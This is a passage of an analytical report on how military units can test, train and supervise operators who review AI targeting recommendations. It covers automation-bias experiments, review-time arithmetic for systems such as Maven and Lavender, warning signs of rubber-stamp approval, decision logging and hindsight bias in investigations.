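The tester then has to adjust the results for the aid's error rate in real use. If the aid is right 98 times in 100, lieutenants who accept 90 per cent of correct labels and reject 60 per cent of wrong ones will be right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if they accepted every label. In 1,000 labels, they would reject 98 correct ones to catch 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The colonel might still accept this trade-off if shooting down a transport is much worse than letting a bomber through, but he should know that he is making it.

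### Cadets and the public at West Point's task

Kahn and her co-authors ran a similar test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had some university education and had taken part in an earlier survey in nine countries.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see every feature clearly. After each answer, most received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. In some rounds participants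 received no advice and could not change their answer.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, where participants could still see enough to check the advice:

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
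| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Four of the nine experimental conditions had AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should produce about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues report. The adjusted estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are a better guide to what happened when the advice was wrong. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

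The figures of 44 and 45 per cent are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so a cadet who kept a correct first answer after receiving correct advice seems to have counted as rejecting the advice. The advice should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If their first answers were right as often as in practice, the cadets already agreed with the advice in about 199 of these rounds, and only about 30 of the 229 recorded rejections would be real.

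The same calculation for the public gives about 300 real rejections. That is roughly four in five of the rounds in which correct advice contradicted them, compared with about half for the cadets. These estimates are rough because the real rounds were harder than practice, but they cast doubt on the paper's finding that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, and on its conclusion that rejecting correct advice was far more common than following wrong advice. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the aid from confidence in one's own answer.

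The lower rate of following wrong advice is better established, but its cause is unclear. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, which suggests that many could barely do the task. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so calling this bias is a little unfair. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

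The groups also differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets had all passed the academy's selection, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, which earned them a small amount of course credit. The cadets knew more about AI, but neither AI background nor practice score predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers took the other differences into account. The experiment therefore does not show that military or AI training made the cadets more careful. It also had no real stakes and did not test omission errors.

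The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", compared with 4.6 per cent when they said it was still in testing. (The paper's text gives the cadets' overall rate as 6.5 per cent but its summary table gives 14, so these two figures are comparable with each other but not with the table's.) Kahn and her co-authors interpret the difference as a sign of well-founded confidence. The cadets' response was sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. If a vendor tells a lieutenant that an aid has been extensively tested, she will probably follow its advice more often, whether or not the testing covered her sector.

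### An Australian test in which labels changed nothing

A second experiment with cadets found little if any reliance on the aid. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watch film clips through the sights of a simulated remote gun. In each clip, a person approached friendly troops, and the trainee had about 20 seconds to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI-style labels on the people and objects, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

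The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Correct labels could have helped, because in one set of clips trainees were less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle. With only 81 trainees, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The researchers had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some to ignore the labels, and that people may also prefer what they can see for themselves. The experiment did not test either explanation. If the first is right, an instructor who tells lieutenants only that "the aid makes mistakes" may lead them to ignore it. The tester would notice this because the lieutenants' final decisions would be almost the same as their first judgements.

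### Knowledge, experience and stated trust

Teaching operators only a little about AI may increase their reliance on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) analysed the nine-country survey of about 9,000 adults from which the West Point comparison group came. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overreliance among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

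These percentages combine rounds with right and wrong advice, so they do not show who relied on the AI too much. Changing an answer in 25 per cent of rounds could be too often or not often enough. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the changes that affected whether an answer was right were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. But only 25 people answered both knowledge questions perfectly, and AI background explained very little of who changed their answer.

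The survey also compared different people instead of teaching anyone, so it does not prove that a short course on machine learning would make a lieutenant overconfident. Still, it gives the instructor a reason to test lieutenants after such a course rather than assume it helped.

Findings differ on how professional experience affects reliance on decision aids. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong AI advice made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. They also cite the 1998 flight-simulator experiment described earlier, in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

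Both findings could be true because they involve different errors. A new radiologist may lack the knowledge to reject a wrong diagnosis. After years of seeing automation report every event, an experienced operator may miss one that it fails to report. Neither study tested this explanation. Until someone does, a unit should test new lieutenants mainly with wrong labels and veterans mainly with missing ones, though each group needs some of both.

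Asking operators how much they trust an aid is easier than testing them, but less informative. Paul Lushenko, an officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers in October 2023 and nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities a month later. Participants read descriptions of imaginary military AI systems and rated how much they trusted each one. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the cadets trusted the systems more than the officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, particularly if the system contributed greatly to the mission.

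The officers trusted a system more when it was highly accurate, did not act entirely on its own and had a non-lethal purpose. Lushenko reports that the most accurate systems scored 0.11 higher than moderately accurate ones on a trust scale from 0 to 1. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy before trusting a strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

Lushenko does not claim that the officers are representative of the armed forces, and his study concerns strategic decisions. More importantly, what people say about AI may not match what they do with it. At West Point, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed its wrong advice. A colonel whose lieutenants say they trust the new aid still needs to find out which of its labels they accept.

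### Practising the aid's failures

An instructor can describe the aid's mistakes or let operators experience them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the second approach in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), where 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly than the others, but the training did not eliminate the risk of over-reliance. The study was small and no lives were at stake, but it is more relevant to training than the comparisons between groups of people.

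The instructor would pick about 20 recorded tracks for the lieutenant from conditions where the aid does badly, such as friendly aircraft with broken transponders. The lieutenant would decide on each one, then learn what the aircraft was and which evidence would have exposed the mistake. The session also needs cases where the aid was right but most people would have doubted it, because otherwise she may learn only that the aid is bad.

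The four outcomes show whether training has helped operators tell when the aid is wrong or only made them distrust it. Suppose that after training, lieutenants in the invented trial accept 20 per cent of wrong labels, down from 40, but reject 30 per cent of correct labels, up from 10. They would be right on 290 of the 400 tracks (210 with correct labels and 80 with wrong ones), down from 330. The training would have made them distrust the aid without helping them spot its errors. The instructor should test them on new tracks, because they may remember the old ones.

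### Practising without the aid

An operator who always has an aid may lose the ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found possible signs of this at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

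Some skills may fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. If this applies to air defence, the lieutenant will forget how to work out what a silent aircraft is doing sooner than she forgets how to use the radio. Her practice without the aid should therefore include difficult tracks, not just drills in switching to the backup equipment.

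Dobos and his co-authors describe a related fear, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. People learn to make ethical decisions by making them, so soldiers who leave hard judgements to a machine may become worse at them. This is plausible, but their experiment was too short to test it.

Hay compares practicing without AI to navigating by map and compass when satellite navigation fails. He wants units to prepare for AI that is wrong or manipulated as well as for AI that is unavailable. The two cases need separate exercises, because a lieutenant may not notice that data is false.

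How often lieutenants need to practise is uncertain, but the unit can find out from the first judgements it already collects. If in January they are right on 75 per cent of tracks before seeing the label, and in December on 65 per cent of equally difficult tracks, they are losing skill. Their final decisions may not show this, because the aid will correct many of their mistakes while it is working.

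### After the model changes

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that an update can make a model more accurate and still worsen its users' performance. People learn where a model makes mistakes, and the new version may make different ones.

Suppose the old version of the lieutenant's aid makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 labels, 30 of them involving silent friendly transports. She knows about the transports and catches all 30, so the other ten mistakes get through. The new version makes only 30 mistakes, but 25 of them involve low-flying helicopters, which the old version handled well. If she catches five of the 30, 25 get through. She may also keep rejecting "hostile" labels on silent aircraft, ten of them wrongly. The model's accuracy has then risen from 96 to 97 per cent, but her wrong decisions have risen from ten to 35.

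To prepare a refresher, the tester runs the old and new versions of the model on the same recorded tracks and picks out the tracks they label differently. The lieutenant most needs to see the new mistakes, but she also needs to see which old mistakes have been fixed. She would learn neither from a note saying "improved accuracy". She should practise on these tracks before her first shift with the new version, and the tester should then repeat the four-outcome count. If the developer updates the model every week, the unit may not have time for this, which is a good reason to accept fewer updates.

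### Why agreement does not measure accuracy

A unit that judges an aid by how often its operators agree with it could be misled, because operators could reach 100 per cent agreement by accepting everything. After Dynamic Front, an exercise in Europe in which soldiers tested targeting software, US Army officials described a goal of raising agreement between AI and human assessments to as much as 90 to 95 per cent, according to Dagens. High agreement would save time, and one colonel said that the Army might need to process upwards of 1,500 targets a day in Europe, which is more than people can manage.

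Agreement can also be high by chance. If 2 per cent of aircraft are hostile, a person and a program that each labelled a random 2 per cent of aircraft hostile would agree about 96 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02), which is above the Army's goal.

Even when an operator and an aid both assess each case, 95 per cent agreement shows only that their accuracy differs by at most five percentage points. Both could be right 97 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent. If each were right on 90 per cent of two-way choices and they made their mistakes independently, they would agree only 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they instead agreed 95 per cent of the time, they would share many of their mistakes, perhaps because they used the same faulty data or because the operator was copying the aid.

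If analysts agreed with the software on 95 per cent of 1,500 targets a day, there would be 75 disagreements to examine. The agreement rate would not show how many of the other 1,425 targets were wrong. To estimate that, a separate team would have to check a random sample of them against evidence that neither the analysts nor the software had used.

In the invented trial, the lieutenants' first judgements matched the aid's labels on 250 of 400 tracks, and their final decisions matched on 310. They changed 60 answers, 45 for the better and 15 for the worse. Agreement would have risen by the same amount if all 60 changes had been for the worse.

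## Approving, refusing and referring recommendations in operations

In the training trials, the lieutenant could only accept or reject a label. In operations, she may also be able to refer the decision upward, to someone with more time, information or authority. The recommended action goes ahead if she approves it, stops if she refuses it, and waits for someone else's decision if she refers it. Even if her orders list all three choices, she may not be able to use them all in practice.

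### What each choice requires

To approve or refuse a recommendation, a junior operator needs time and some information that did not come from the aid. To refuse, she also needs the authority to stop the action and some confidence that she will not suffer for it. To refer the recommendation, she needs a senior person who answers and a rule for what happens until they do.

The lieutenant has 20 seconds. If she needs ten to reach the colonel and 15 to explain the problem, she cannot refer the recommendation, regardless of her orders. The captain, who has two minutes, could make one call. In a third invented case, a sergeant in a targeting cell reviews ground targets that software proposes for artillery. Most of his targets are not about to attack anyone, so the artillery can usually hold fire while his major decides. But for the lieutenant, waiting has the same effect as refusing the recommendation,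 and the aircraft may be a bomber.

The major's time is limited too. If the sergeant's cell refers 75 targets a day and each takes the major ten minutes, he will spend twelve and a half hours on them.

Information is independent only if it could be right when the aid is wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision he made without AI as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and then his snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. His three sources agreed, but the snipers and gunners may have seen what the intercepts had led them to expect (he does not say whether they knew about the intercepts). Ramos thinks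 software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

Software can also produce agreement of this kind. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that targeting systems with low accuracy feed into one another. If a detector passes its output to an identifier, which passes its own to a ranking tool, and each is right 90 per cent of the time, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A sergeant who sees three matching outputs may mistake them for independent confirmations.

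Armies already give junior people the authority to stop some actions. In US Army artillery, anyone who sees an unsafe act can call "check firing", and the guns stop before anyone discusses the reason. The sergeant needs a similar rule for proposed targets, especially since the law sometimes requires him to refuse them.

A commander can punish a refusal informally, with a lukewarm sentence in the operator's annual report or a month of night shifts. The colonel can make this harder by sending refusals to the tester instead of the officer who writes that report, and by keeping the number of refusals out of it.

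### How a choice disappears

As the tempo rises, operators usually stop referring recommendations first, because referral takes longest. They then stop making the checks that might justify a refusal. They can still approve recommendations at any tempo, because approval takes one press.

A quota can take away the option to refuse even when there is plenty of time. If the sergeant's shift has to pass 60 targets and the software proposes 60, he cannot refuse one without missing the quota. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the software has to propose about 67 for him to refuse the bad ones and still pass 60. A chart comparing the day shift with the night shift can have the same effect as a quota, even if nobody calls it one.

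Rank influences a sergeant's decision when he learns a superior's view first. If a proposal arrives with a general's approval already on it, refusing it means disagreeing with the general. The screen can hide earlier approvals until the sergeant has recorded his own decision, but this will not help if the general announced at the morning briefing that he wanted the site destroyed.

### Maven, from exercises to the war with Iran

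Before 2026, the best-known evidence on Maven came from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Citing a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. According to Probasco's study, the corps's goal was a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. At that rate, if all 20 people made decisions, each would have had 72 seconds per decision.

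The comparison covers output and staff numbers, but not the ranks of the 20 people or how many of the software's suggestions they refused. The exercises also could not reproduce an enemy who was seriously trying to deceive the staff.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He defined neither measure, so the "seconds" may refer to a computer's calculation rather than a person's review. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*,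 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when.

NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* describes how Maven identifies objects, gives potential targets confidence scores, suggests weapons and ranks courses of action. A person then orders the strike or seeks further approval. The description doesn't mention refusal, but it is brief and may be incomplete. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. It also quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration from a lawsuit against xAI. According to the declaration, the company's Grok chatbot contributed to Maven workflows that helped forces use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

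An article in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure is inferred, since nobody timed a reviewer. It assumes one decision at a time, but several teams could have worked in parallel, and planners may have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war. The same calculation for 13,000 targets over 30 days gives about three minutes and 20 seconds.

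Little is known about what junior operators did in the war. Stanley counts over 50,000 Maven users, from the "forward-deployed operator" to the president, so many must be junior. The Army's intelligence chief says the Army is using AI to speed up targeting from brigade level upwards, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*, and brigade staffs include many captains and sergeants. But none of these accounts shows how many juniors reviewed targets, how long they had, or how often they refused or referred one. Former officials offered only an informed opinion when they told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the software had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up.

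### Lavender and the disputed seconds

The Israeli military's Lavender system identified people in Gaza as potential targets, about 37,000 of them according to a Guardian report that NDTV cites. The best-known account of its use, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants and that its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

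Kahn and colleagues consider it "likely incorrect" that reviewers had only seconds for each recommendation, as the first reports said. Relying on later Washington Post reporting, they attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But they address the dispute in a footnote and give no review times of their own. Two years after the first reports, Just Security still cites reporting that operators often treated the system's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

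The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. One officer can truthfully report spending 20 seconds at his own desk even if that was not the rule for the whole army. If commanders accepted lower confidence, more wrong names would have reached the reviewers, who would have needed more time to check each one.

The published accounts do not establish the reviewers' ranks, how many names they refused, or what happened to anyone who refused. If one person had reviewed all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each, the work would have taken about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would have taken about 6,170 hours, which 20 people on twelve-hour shifts could finish in 26 days. If the reviews really lasted only 20 seconds, that was because of how many people someone decided to assign and how soon someone decided to strike, not because of the software.

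### Delta and the Ukrainian tools

Kahn and colleagues list Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta as Ukrainian tools that combine battlefield data and offer recommendations. GIS Arta matches reported targets with artillery units. The role of junior operators is clearer here than in the other two cases, since they enter drone missions and report enemy positions themselves. It is unclear whether a crew can refuse a target from Delta's Target Hub module, how often crews do so and what their superiors say about it.

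In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (March 2025), an analyst says that every branch of the forces she had spoken to wanted people to stay involved because they did not yet trust the technology, which still produced too many false positives. This is some evidence of caution, but she was talking about drones that could find and attack targets by themselves, so her remarks do not show how a crew treats a recommendation on Delta's map.

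Maven had a trial in Ukraine, which an American general called its "laboratory". NDTV reports that the Americans had removed advanced functions, such as precise targeting data, from the version used there. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how operators behave with the full system.

### Does speed leave more time to judge?

Officials who favour faster targeting say it relieves people of work they do badly. Stanley recalls that in 2017 analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, who commands a US Army task force in Europe, told reporters that the main gain is in memory. According to Dagens, he said software replaces the weeks analysts spend reconnecting information scattered across thousands of reports. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, says in Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets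 daily* (2026) that a person no longer has to track 600 objects by hand but still makes the final decision. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the competitive case to the Senate, citing AI's advantage in "targeting cycles".

Critics reply that the final decision can become a formality. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, heard five witnesses on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance warned that the human role could be reduced to an "approval button". Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at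 the University of Massachusetts Boston, spoke about a reviewer's need for time, information and the ability to challenge advice.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, but no serving operators or Pentagon officials. The witnesses made a good case about what reviewers need, but the hearing did not record how much of that reviewers already have.

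Other critics go further. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by citing a shortage of time they created themselves. This argument is persuasive in the sergeant's case, because the commander chose the pace, but less so in the lieutenant's, because the 20 seconds available depend on the aircraft. A joint statement published by Amnesty International (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), including decision aids. That would prevent operators from wrongly approving AI advice, but it would also deprive them of any aid that warns about civilians or friendly troops.

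Much of the disagreement is about what commanders do with the time they save. A cell might have ten hours of analysts' time and ten targets a day, with each target taking 50 minutes of gathering information and ten minutes of judgement. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the cell could keep to ten targets and spend 55 minutes judging each. It could also keep the ten minutes of judgement and handle 40 targets, or cut judgement to one minute and handle 100. In all three cases, the commander could report that gathering information is ten times faster.

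The tenfold rise on the first day in Iran suggests that American forces used at least part of the saving to increase volume, though extra staff and earlier preparation could explain some of the rise. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor in November that these systems exist mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

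A War on the Rocks article proposes a middle course, in which armed forces redesign oversight and use AI to challenge their own targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could help the sergeant if the AI checking the recommendation has separate data, but if it reads the same outdated database, it will find nothing wrong. The article also acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

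Developers are still trying to speed up targeting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described one such tool in June. That month Congress was considering controls on AI for targeting and strike planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, which amounts to automatic referral, but it would not catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence. Just Security notes that the Senate's bills do not settle how much time, information and independence reviewers need. On 2 November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still listing questions for defence officials about AI targeting.

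### A day with 1,500 proposed targets

The Army's figure of 1,500 targets a day is a planning requirement. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter told reporters that his command in Europe must be able to develop, keep track of and pass on at least that many in 24 hours, Military Times reports. He was not counting AI proposals, but suppose that software proposes 1,500 targets and the sergeant's cell has to review them all:

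seconds for each target = reviewers on duty × 86,400 ÷ targets per day

One reviewer working without a pause has 57.6 seconds for each target. With five on duty at a time, each reviewer has 288 seconds per target. If each takes a ten-minute break every hour, these times fall to 48 and 240 seconds. Keeping five people on duty around the clock takes 15 people on eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for illness or leave.

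The commander can compare these figures with the time each check takes. The times below are invented, and a unit should measure its own.

| Check | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the proposal and its evidence | 20 | 20 |
| Compare the location with the list of protected sites | 15 | 35 |
| Record the decision and the reason | 10 | 45 |
| Open the newest image and check its date | 45 | 90 |
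| Look for friendly units nearby | 30 | 120 |
| Search a separate database for civilian use | 90 | 210 |
| Call someone who can see the target | 180 | 390 |

A single reviewer who takes breaks has time for only the first three checks. These checks compare the proposal with records that may contain the same mistake, so a school that the database still lists as a military site would pass all three. This reportedly happened before the American strike at Minab in Iran. Five reviewers can do the first six checks with 30 seconds left over, but they cannot make the call.

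Targets may also arrive in surges, which an average doesn't show. If 500 of the targets arrive within two hours, five reviewers working without breaks have 72 seconds for each, which is again only enough for the first three checks. A reviewer with a doubt then has no time to explain it to the major.

The commander needs nine reviewers on duty to fit in all seven checks. If he has only five, they can properly review about 920 targets a day, and he has to tell his superior that the other 580 will wait. He could also sort the targets. Five reviewers with breaks could spend 90 seconds on each of 1,200 simple ones, such as artillery firing from open fields, and 14 minutes on each of 300 difficult ones, such as buildings in towns. This leaves no spare time for surges, and somebody has to check a random sample of the "simple" targets in case the sorting is wrong.

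He also has to decide whether 1,500 is the number to review or the number to approve. If the cell must approve 1,500 and correctly refuses one in ten, the software has to propose about 1,667. The five reviewers would then have 216 seconds for each, down from 240, so every correct refusal would leave them less time for the next target.

Extra staff would not give the lieutenant more than 20 seconds. Her colonel could place a radar further forward so that the label appears earlier, move the charter flights away from the depot, or limit the conditions in which she may fire alone.

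### Signs that approval has become a formality

A supervisor can take four measures from the log without asking anyone how carefully they work. Each has an innocent explanation, which he can test:

| Warning sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total approval | Share of proposals approved, by person and by type of target | The proposals are nearly all right | Have a separate team check a random sample of approvals against other evidence |
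| Falling review time | Share of approvals faster than the required checks allow | Reviewers have become quicker | Time an experienced reviewer doing every check |
| No referrals | Referrals per 1,000 proposals, by shift and by the senior officer on duty | No case needed one | Add an exercise case that the orders say to refer |
| Identical written reasons | Share of approvals with the same text | The cases are alike, or the form supplies the text | Ask for one fact specific to the target, such as the date of the image |

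The approval rate needs the most careful interpretation. If 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent, and a supervisor who wants more refusals will only get correct proposals refused. But if the sergeant approves 200 in a row, the chance that all 200 were right is less than 2 per cent. The Army's goal of high agreement between analysts and software makes the approval rate harder to interpret.

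Review time is better evidence when the supervisor looks at individual cases. In the example, opening the newest image takes 45 seconds, so a sergeant who approved a target after 22 seconds had not seen that image. An average could hide such approvals if the sergeant spends ten minutes on a few targets and a few seconds on the rest. It also helps to count referrals separately for each senior officer on duty. If the cell refers eight targets a night to one major and none to another, the difference is probably due to the second major.

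When several of these signs appear together, the supervisor should first compare the number of proposals that arrived on that shift with the number of people available to review them. If there wasn't enough time for the checks, reprimanding the sergeant will lead to longer written reasons, but the reviews will still take 22 seconds. The supervisor has to reduce the number of proposals or add reviewers, and then measure again.

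## Recording decisions and investigating harm

If a log shows that an operator approved a target in 22 seconds, and the target turns out to be a school, investigators will use that log to work out what happened and who is responsible. An ordinary software log is poorly suited to this because developers design it for finding faults in the program, and it may not show what the operator could see on the screen.

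### What a decision record must hold

A decision record stores what the aid showed, what the operator did and when. It should let an investigator reconstruct the choice as the operator faced it. The entries below describe the fictional shooting of the charter transport, with the lieutenant using her original screen.

| What to record | What it helps to settle | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether an update or a setting led to the label | Version 4.2, installed six days earlier |
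| Inputs, with the age of each | What the model had to work with | Radar one second old, no transponder reply, flight plans ten minutes old |
| The screen as shown | What the lieutenant could see | Flashing "HOSTILE 91%"; flight plans on another page, with no sign of their age |
| Confidence | How sure the aid appeared, and whether anyone had checked the figure against results | 91 per cent, unchecked |
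| Time available | Whether she could have done more | 20 seconds |
| Operator's actions | What she did, and in what order | Began the radio call after 2 seconds, ended it after 17, accepted after 18 |
| Voice | What other people told her | No reply from the aircraft, no call from the colonel |
| Orders in force | What she had to do, and who approved it | The colonel's order letting her fire alone |
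| Information held elsewhere | What could have reached her but did not | Fault report in the air traffic log, ten minutes old |

The aid cannot record the last item because it never received the data. Somebody has to collect that data from air traffic control before the controllers' system deletes it.

Recording the actual screen is more reliable than storing only the inputs and recreating the screen later, because a newer version of the display software might add an "old data" mark that the lieutenant never saw. At two megabits a second, a twelve-hour shift takes up 10.8 gigabytes, and two shifts a day for six months take up about 3.9 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The unit needs to keep recordings that long because the crew may not learn what an aircraft was until six weeks after the shot. If the aid includes a language model, the record also needs to include the exact text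 the model produced, since the same request may produce a different answer the next day.

The clocks also have to agree. Suppose the radar's clock records the label at 02:14:00 and the console's clock records the keystroke at 02:14:13. If the console's clock is five seconds behind the radar's, the lieutenant took 18 seconds rather than 13, and had time to finish her radio call.

Even a complete record shows only what was in front of the operator. It can prove that a fault report was on her screen, but not that she noticed it.

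### Protecting, convicting and performing

In the invented case, the record protects the lieutenant. It shows that she called the aircraft as her procedure required, that the flight plans were old and that the fault report never reached her. Without the record, she would have only her own testimony to dispute the vendor's account. But if it showed that she accepted the label after three seconds without calling the aircraft, a prosecutor could use it as evidence that she neglected a duty.

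The record also draws attention to the operator because it covers her actions in the most detail. It includes the time of each keystroke, while the integrator's decision months earlier to leave out the air traffic log may be documented only in an email. Investigators who start with her may not go on to examine anyone else's decisions, which is one way she becomes a moral crumple zone. The unit can reduce this risk by recording earlier decisions with the same care: who set a threshold, approved a filter or left out a data feed, when, and why.

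An operator who knows that she is being recorded continuously may spend time creating a favorable record instead of attending to her task. The lieutenant might read the label aloud for the recording when she should be listening for a pilot's reply, or call the colonel, knowing that he cannot answer in time, to show that she asked. For his routine reviews, the colonel needs the times and the required checks, but not recordings of her voice or screen. A safety officer outside his chain of command could keep those recordings sealed until somebody is hurt or nearly hurt, which would also stop people whom they might embarrass from editing them. Some of the pressure will remain because the lieutenant will know that a prosecutor could open the recordings.

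### Judging a decision after learning the result

Hindsight bias makes a result seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of events and told some of them how each event had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when Fischhoff had made it up. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered, and most did not realize it had influenced them.

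Professional reviewers also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review the care of injured patients, and varied only whether the injury was described as temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may not help. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said it should. They told another group that the city had not taken the precaution and had then flooded, and 57 per cent of that group called the city negligent. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference. Making people argue for another outcome works better. Arkes and colleagues (1988) found less hindsight bias among neuropsychologists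 who had to give reasons for each possible diagnosis.

An investigation can also hide the outcome from some of the people who judge the decision. One officer removes anything from the file that reveals what the aircraft was. He then plays the recording, at normal speed and without pauses, to lieutenants from other batteries who have not heard about the incident. He mixes it with recordings of cases that ended well, so that they cannot assume a disaster. They have 20 seconds to decide, as the original operator did.

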